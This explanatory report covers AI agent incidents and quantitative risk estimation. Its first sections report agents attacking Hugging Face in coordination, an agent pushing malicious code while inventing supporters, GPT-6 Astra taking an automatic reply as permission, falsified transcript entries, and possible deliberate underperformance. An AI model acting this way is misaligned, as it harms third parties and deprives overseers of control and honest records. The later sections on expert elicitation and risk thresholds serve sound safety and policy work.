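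According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a regulator judging by size would have had no reason to single it out. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) adds that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, though METR did not check this claim. If the claim is right, the model was more dangerous in internal testing than it would have been as a public service, at least for harm of this kind.

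#### Why capability tests would not have predicted it

Capability tests could have shown that the models were able to break into servers, but not that they would do so unasked, because testers ask for the attack and record whether it works. ExploitGym was itself such a test, and its pass-or-fail score would not have revealed an attack on another company.

Most tests also run each agent alone, so their scores are a poor guide to what hundreds of agents can do together. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself. Some agents, for instance, risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

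The rate of bad behaviour also depended heavily on circumstances. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were no more than 3.5% of them. But among the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. A test that never put agents in contact with one another would have missed the condition under which nearly all of them joined.

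There was direct evidence of the problem before the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier, and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Records of what the models had done contained those signs, and would have been more useful than another capability score.

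### How AISI measured unrequested attacks

The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests happened in the same month, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the details. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases had come close to causing harm.

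Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are not directly comparable, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left. A faulty prompt had also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits, but in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought the instruction necessary.

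In September, AISI tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the first two percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. With those counts and independent runs, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

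How often a model completes attacks depends on its ability as well as its propensity to attack. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one always succeeded while the other succeeded a fifth of the time, they would complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs. Ability may explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol, but probably not all of it, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. The distinction between ability and propensity matters little to a victim, but a developer needs it to decide whether to change what the model tries or to limit what it can reach.

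AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked permission first, which neither older model did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed the simulation and changed its behaviour as a result. AISI concluded that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation, but did not estimate how often it would occur.

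OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model is better behaved, but both sets of results can be correct. A model may stay within its limits in ordinary programming and break them in a long, difficult attack where its permission is ambiguous, so no single propensity score would hold in every setting. AISI's conditions are more informative about severe risk where a developer runs agents on hard tasks with few filters, while OpenAI's are closer to how most customers use the model.

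### Incident records as evidence

An incident shows that a behaviour can occur outside the situations testers thought to build. It also provides information that no capability score contains, including what happened afterwards and what stopped the harm. AISI learned from its July incident that its instructions had been too loose, and that a careful volunteer on a software project had been an important safeguard.

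Reports of such events have become common. Help Net Security lists two more: Claude models entered three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own tests, and an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. METR (2026) grades agent incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and one for what it did to avoid detection. The scales help distinguish a harmless mistake from an early form of a serious problem, even when neither caused damage.

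Counts of incidents are much harder to use than descriptions of them. Ten reported incidents could come from a hundred runs or a hundred million, and companies have reasons not to report them. A company that watches its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one. AISI's report is unusually valuable because it gives the number of runs, including the 112 in which AISI found nothing.

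Databases also differ in what they include. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records the launch of a model and reports no harm. Its summary was written by AI. The entry may be useful as a warning of a possible hazard, but a regulator who added it to a count of attacks would be mixing possible hazards with actual attacks.

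A model's contribution is even harder to establish when the attackers are people. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish public broadcaster, describes a large AI-assisted attack in late November 2026 on the UK department that pays state benefits. Five days later, millions of claimants still could not use many of its online services, and the government had not said who was responsible. Even if investigators identified the attackers, they would need to know which model the attackers used and whether the attack could have succeeded without it before treating it as evidence of uplift.

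Investigators also depend on records that the developer holds and that agents may have altered. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident. These were all small tests, but METR could not rule out others. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read most of the material and could not question the main model. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in more depth, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

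Developers can turn a known incident into a test for the next model. AISI considers this one of the main lessons of its September results and thinks evaluators could do it on a much larger scale. Such tests would not catch kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI describes finding those as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

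## Estimating risk from capability scores

A regulator who has test scores, uplift trials and incident reports still has to decide whether the danger is large enough to act on. A risk estimate combines this evidence into one quantity, such as expected harm per year. Few researchers have tried to produce one for AI, and those who have rely mostly on expert judgement.

### The formula

For misuse, the usual method multiplies four factors for each scenario (each kind of attack) and adds up the results:

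expected yearly harm = sum over scenarios of (actors × attempts × chance of success × damage)

Actors are the people or groups who try this kind of attack, attempts are the number of times each tries in a year, and damage is the average loss when an attack succeeds. AI can change all four factors. It may bring in people who previously lacked the skill, let each attacker work faster, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or help attackers choose richer victims.

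In an invented scenario, 100 groups each attack companies twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $10 million of damage per success. With AI help, there are 150 groups, each makes three attempts, and 8% of attempts succeed:

- without AI, 100 × 2 × 5% × $10 million = $100 million a year;
- with AI, 150 × 3 × 8% × $10 million = $360 million a year.

The marginal risk is therefore $260 million a year. No factor rose by more than 60%, but together they multiplied the harm by 3.6. A hacking test bears most directly on the chance of success. The increase in that factor alone would have raised the harm only to $160 million. The rest of the increase comes from the extra attackers and attempts, which depend on people's motives and costs as well as on the model.

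#### How errors combine

Suppose that each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent and log-normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 × ln 3 = ln 9

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 9, so an estimate of $360 million represents a range from $40 million to $3.2 billion. If all four errors went in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 81.

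The average is also higher than the middle estimate, because a few very bad possibilities raise it. If the factor of 3 marks a 90% range for each input, a middle estimate of $360 million corresponds to an average of about $880 million. Analysts with the same beliefs could report either figure, so readers need to know whether they are seeing the average or the middle estimate.

Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. If nobody knows the damage per attack but AI does not change it, an error in estimating it scales both totals equally, so their ratio is still 3.6. An analyst may therefore be fairly sure that AI has increased a risk severalfold without knowing how large the risk was originally.

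### From benchmark tasks to a risk estimate

The most detailed published method comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in six steps, developed mainly on cyberattacks.

They first choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, common in the past or likely to change with AI. They then break each scenario into the four factors and split the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete. For cyberattacks, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines.

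The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from crime statistics and past cases. A specialist then checks the figures. To test this check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer and one scenario.

To link each factor to AI, the researchers choose a benchmark as a risk indicator and rank its tasks by difficulty. They pick about five tasks, from easy to hard, to represent different levels of capability. For each task, experts estimate what the factor's value would be if attackers had full use of a model and that task were the hardest it could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten.

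The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They answer alone, discuss one another's reasons, and then answer again. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. A scenario with ten factors and five levels needs 50 estimates in each round, which can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers skip probabilities that are already at least 85% without AI.

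The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time keeps each expert's related estimates together. The results show the average harm and the range of harm consistent with the experts' beliefs.

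For quantities such as damage, the simulation turns an expert's answers into a curve whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

The lowest and highest values here are the ends of the fitted curve. If they are $1 million and $49 million and the best guess is $10 million, the average is $15 million. The values near the upper end raise the average even though the expert thinks they are unlikely.

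Murray and colleagues report that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs at bottlenecks, which they define as steps that take at least 10% of the resources. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood and severity, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, instead of exact probabilities. Bands give less detail, but they suit inputs that are uncertain by a factor of 3 or more.

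### The pilot on malware

SaferAI first tried the central step in isolation. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group would be to create and install working malware after tricking its way into a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI.

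The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The five chosen exercises had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. Seven experts completed the two-hour online workshop, which allowed 15 minutes for each exercise. The researchers later excluded two of them for misreading the question. The other five put the chance of success at 30 to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve even the hardest exercises.

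If nothing else changed, the first result would multiply the harm in this scenario by 1.2 to 1.4 and the second by 1.6 to 2.6. The second range is wide largely because the two discussion groups gave different estimates. For an exercise that had taken people about four hours, the experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60%, and both remaining experts in the other gave 33%.

The first group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so a model this good would help them a great deal. The second group thought that hacking exercises are tidy puzzles, while real malware has to work amid many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The experts had all seen the same results but disagreed about what they meant. Murray and colleagues recognise that more exercises of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement, and they recommend tests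 closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

The format may also have pushed the estimates upwards. Some participants said that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their answer each time.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) were the first to apply the full method on a large scale, to nine kinds of cyberattack, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They measured all harm in dollars and used two indicators, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They compared a world without useful AI to worlds with AI at two levels of capability. The first level was the best performance in October 2025, when leading models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was that of a model that could solve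 the hardest tasks they had selected from each.

| Scenario | Attacker | Change in estimated harm with 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and altered invoices | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Largest increase |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Increase |
| Stealing login details to sell | One to three people with about $10,000 | Increase |
| Flooding a service with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Increase |
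| Ransomware against a small company | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Increase |
| Ransomware against a large company | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | A leading state-level hacking unit | Increase |
| Sabotage of a very large electricity company | A leading state-level hacking unit | Increase |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A top unit of a leading state | Decrease |

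Estimated harm was generally much higher again at the second level of capability. The main cause of the increases was a larger number of attackers in some of the nine scenarios, and a better chance of success or more damage per attack in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because attackers who strike more often are more likely to be caught.

These results are less reliable than they appear in the table, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) play five specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist reviewed the model's estimates for implausible values.

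Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the two sets can be compared. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when multiplied through the risk model, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. Using human rather than simulated experts therefore changed the result more than many differences between AI models would.

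The two decreases are probably largely artefacts. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, though such attackers could stop using it. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, a best guess of $10 million with a long upper end gave an average of $15 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $11 million but gives a range of $8 million to $14 million, the average is $11 million. The estimated damage then falls by 27%, even though the expert thinks AI slightly increases the damage.

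Human experts made mistakes too. One estimated a factor's value with AI at only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. They are more confident in comparisons, such as which attacks deserve attention first. Even these comparisons need care when one scenario uses human estimates and another uses simulated ones.

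### A forecast for pandemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated the whole risk at once, which is simpler than multiplying separate factors.

The median specialist put the chance at 0.3% a year. If AI models could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. Over ten years, these figures correspond to chances of about 3% and 14%. The specialists thought that compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on models would remove most of the increase, lowering the median to 0.4%.

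Most of the forecasters expected models to reach this level only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in 2025. Their forecast can still hold despite this mistake, because it applies whenever models reach that level. But people who misjudged when the capability would arrive may also have misjudged its effects. They also answered before the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit on its core tasks, which is a reason to think 1.5% is too high for the models of 2025, at least for novices.

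An estimate can also start from evidence closer to the harm, such as the result of an uplift trial. Righetti, whom Murray and colleagues cite, asks how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled a further 10 percentage points of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. An estimator who starts from such a result doesn't have to guess how a score on a written test translates into laboratory success, but still has to judge how many people with that ability would want to attack and what would happen if they did.

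### How far to trust the estimates

#### Disagreement and shared error

Averaging estimates can hide why people disagree. In the malware pilot, an average of the two groups would match neither group's view, and the reason for the split would be more useful to a regulator than the number. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The simulated experts in the cyber study varied less than the human ones, but all five were the same language model and probably shared its errors.

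Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted their confidence sensibly and others hardly did. However, the group's average could itself be wrong, and this test would not detect that.

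#### Missing scenarios and missing links

The total leaves out the risk from any scenario that nobody has modelled. The nine cyber scenarios lean towards attacks that have been common in the past, so they would miss a new kind of attack made possible by AI. Some new attacks also have no usable baseline. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, so the analyst has to invent the number of attackers.

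The calculation also leaves out some interactions between factors. A higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but the cyber models do not include this effect. They also do not account for better defences. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, so good safeguards would lower the estimates. One could add a factor for access. If only a quarter of the additional attacks remained possible behind safeguards, the marginal harm of $260 million in the invented scenario would fall to $65 million.

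If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately did badly, the estimates that depend on its scores would be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, once included, would outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation.

Saturated benchmarks cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. In the cyber study, the experts gave no estimates for models more capable than the hardest chosen task requires. The models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network in 2026 are probably past that point, so the study can at best give a lower limit on their risk.

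#### Rare events

Experts asked for the average damage of an attack tend to picture a typical one. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 successful attacks cost $10 million each and the last costs $50 billion. The average is about $60 million, six times the typical loss, because of one event that the expert may never have seen. Murray and colleagues accept that their method handles such cases badly and suggest modelling them separately.

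There is hardly any record against which to check estimates of pandemic risk. If the true chance of a human-caused epidemic of this size is 0.3% a year, the probability of a decade without one is 97%. If the chance is 1.5% a year, the probability is still 86%, so ten years without one would barely favour the lower figure. Some scientists also suspect that human activity caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, and the origin of Covid-19 is unresolved, so even the past count is disputed.

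Predictions about cybercrime can be tested sooner. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per ransomware group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before uplift trials. Either test could show that the method is wrong, but it would be hard to tell what caused a rise in attacks because attackers, defenders and AI models all change at the same time.

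#### Loss of control

The formula fits least well when the model acts without being asked, because there is no human attacker to count and no baseline without AI. The number of runs could replace the number of attackers, and the model's propensity could replace the number of attempts, but that propensity varies greatly with the situation, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Copies of a model are also far from independent. A million runs with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful act would produce ten such acts on average. Ten agents acting together might be harder to contain than ten isolated acts at different times. The worst outcomes, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, have never happened, so nobody can estimate their severity from past losses. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

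#### Why defenders use numbers anyway

Defenders of such estimates reply that leaving out the numbers does not make a judgement more accurate. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if nobody wrote it down. If it calls the risk "low", critics cannot tell whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the meaning of the word, and they cannot easily prove the company wrong. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to test, because flat damage would be strong evidence against it.

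This is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but a weaker one for basing decisions on them alone. An exact figure can look more reliable than the guesses behind it, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the main arguments against risk thresholds. Publishing each factor with its range reduces the problem, since outsiders can replace an input they doubt and see how much the result changes.

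### Adding up to global risk

An estimate for one model or one kind of attack covers only part of global risk. Murray and colleagues had to define their scenarios narrowly to estimate them, and they say that covering much more of the total would take many more models. Even with a complete set of scenarios, adding the estimates together would raise several problems.

The main problem in estimating misuse risk is that AI models are substitutes for one another. If three companies offer equally useful models, attackers can switch when one is withdrawn. Each model's marginal risk may then be close to zero, although the three together add $260 million of harm a year. A regulator who approved each model because it added little risk would miss nearly all of that harm, while one who attributed the full $260 million to each model would count it three times.

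The risk from models taking unrequested actions can grow with the number of developers, because each developer's agents are an additional source of accidents. If ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of a serious incident, and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If all ten rely on the same faulty monitoring software, the chance of any incident may stay near 1%, but all ten could fail at once.

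Such shared failures are one reason expected harm is not enough to describe a global risk. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach this year, and the breaches are independent, about ten companies will suffer one, and 100 breaches are practically impossible. If all the companies instead depend on one program that has a 1% chance of being broken, the expected number of breaches is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies are hit together. Emergency services might cope with ten breaches but be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once. For catastrophes, regulators therefore also need the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount.

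National estimates can leave out most of the harm. If only 5% of the victims of the hypothetical attacks live in the country that regulates the model, a government that counted only domestic losses would count $13 million of the added $260 million. It would have little reason to require expensive safeguards, even if their worldwide benefits exceeded their cost. Countries with weaker defences or health systems may also suffer more from the same attack, so one country's losses cannot be scaled up by population to estimate losses elsewhere.

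A global estimate has to include losses larger than any on record. If a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, each tenfold range of losses contributes equally to expected harm. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion matter as much as those between $1 billion and $10 billion, though a short record may contain none in the higher range. The total depends on the size of loss at which the analyst thinks this pattern stops, which past data cannot show. For pandemics or loss of control, the largest losses could include the death of a large part of humanity, and a small change in the assumed probability of that outcome can change the total by more than all other losses combined.

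No published study has solved these problems for AI as a whole. A single figure for AI's global risk is therefore mostly somebody's judgement, even if part of it comes from a detailed calculation.

### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues propose using training compute as a first filter and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. They would use it mainly to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

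In many industries, companies compare an estimated risk directly with a limit and add precautions until the estimate is below it. For AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer an indirect approach. Their precedent is the American nuclear regulator, which uses risk thresholds to work out what safety measures to require. In an invented example, a regulator decides that a type of model may add at most $100 million of expected harm a year, and experts estimate the harm at three levels of capability.

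| Capability level | Added harm without safeguards | Added harm if safeguards prevent 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $8 million |
| 2 | $260 million | $52 million |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

The regulator would set the capability threshold at level 2 and require these safeguards for models that reach it. At level 3, these safeguards would no longer be enough, and the developer would need ones that prevent at least 93% of the harm. Once these requirements are set, developers could rely on capability tests in their daily work without making a new risk estimate for every model.

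The choice is harder because the estimates are uncertain. If they could be wrong by a factor of 9, the harm at level 1 could be as high as $360 million, so a cautious regulator might require safeguards there too. If the true figure at level 2 is $29 million, the safeguards there are an unnecessary expense. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform such decisions but not determine them. They would give the estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

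They still see advantages in stating a risk threshold. A company that commits to a limit in advance finds it harder to decide that the risk is acceptable once a profitable model is ready. A common limit also helps the company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, and lets it replace a precaution with a better one. SaferAI's researchers would use risk thresholds more directly. Murray and colleagues object that with capability thresholds alone, nobody knows how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether the reduction is enough.

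### What level is intolerable?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the way a model is used, so the promise did not commit them to any probability of harm. The table compares published limits from other industries with definitions of severe harm from AI.

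| Source | Harm | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | At most one in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
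| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |

The two AI definitions differ in severity by a factor of about 100. Neither includes a probability, so they specify which harms count as severe but not how much risk of those harms is too much. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a complete threshold could, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They don't propose specific numbers, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

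Copying a risk limit from another industry would be a mistake, because each limit depends on a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour. At one failure per billion flight-hours, one aircraft in constant flight would fail about once in 114,000 years. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, the same limit allows a failure about every 11 years. An AI limit could apply to each model, each developer or the whole world, and a probability that is strict for one model may be lax for hundreds.

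The British nuclear limits are even less suitable for global risks. In the pandemic forecast, AI added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 1.5 in 10 million for each of the world's 8 billion people. This would be "broadly acceptable" under the nuclear standard, even though the risk of a very large disaster rises fivefold. The standard protects individuals near a particular plant, but the same small risk to everyone on Earth adds up to thousands of deaths, possibly all in one event.

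A threshold for AI would therefore have to specify at least the kind of harm, its severity, its probability, the period, and whose models it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that somebody also has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. For example, a model that speeds up vaccine research might lower the risk of death from natural epidemics while raising the risk from deliberate ones. Better risk estimates alone would not settle how much added risk from deliberate epidemics a society should accept in exchange for less risk from natural ones.
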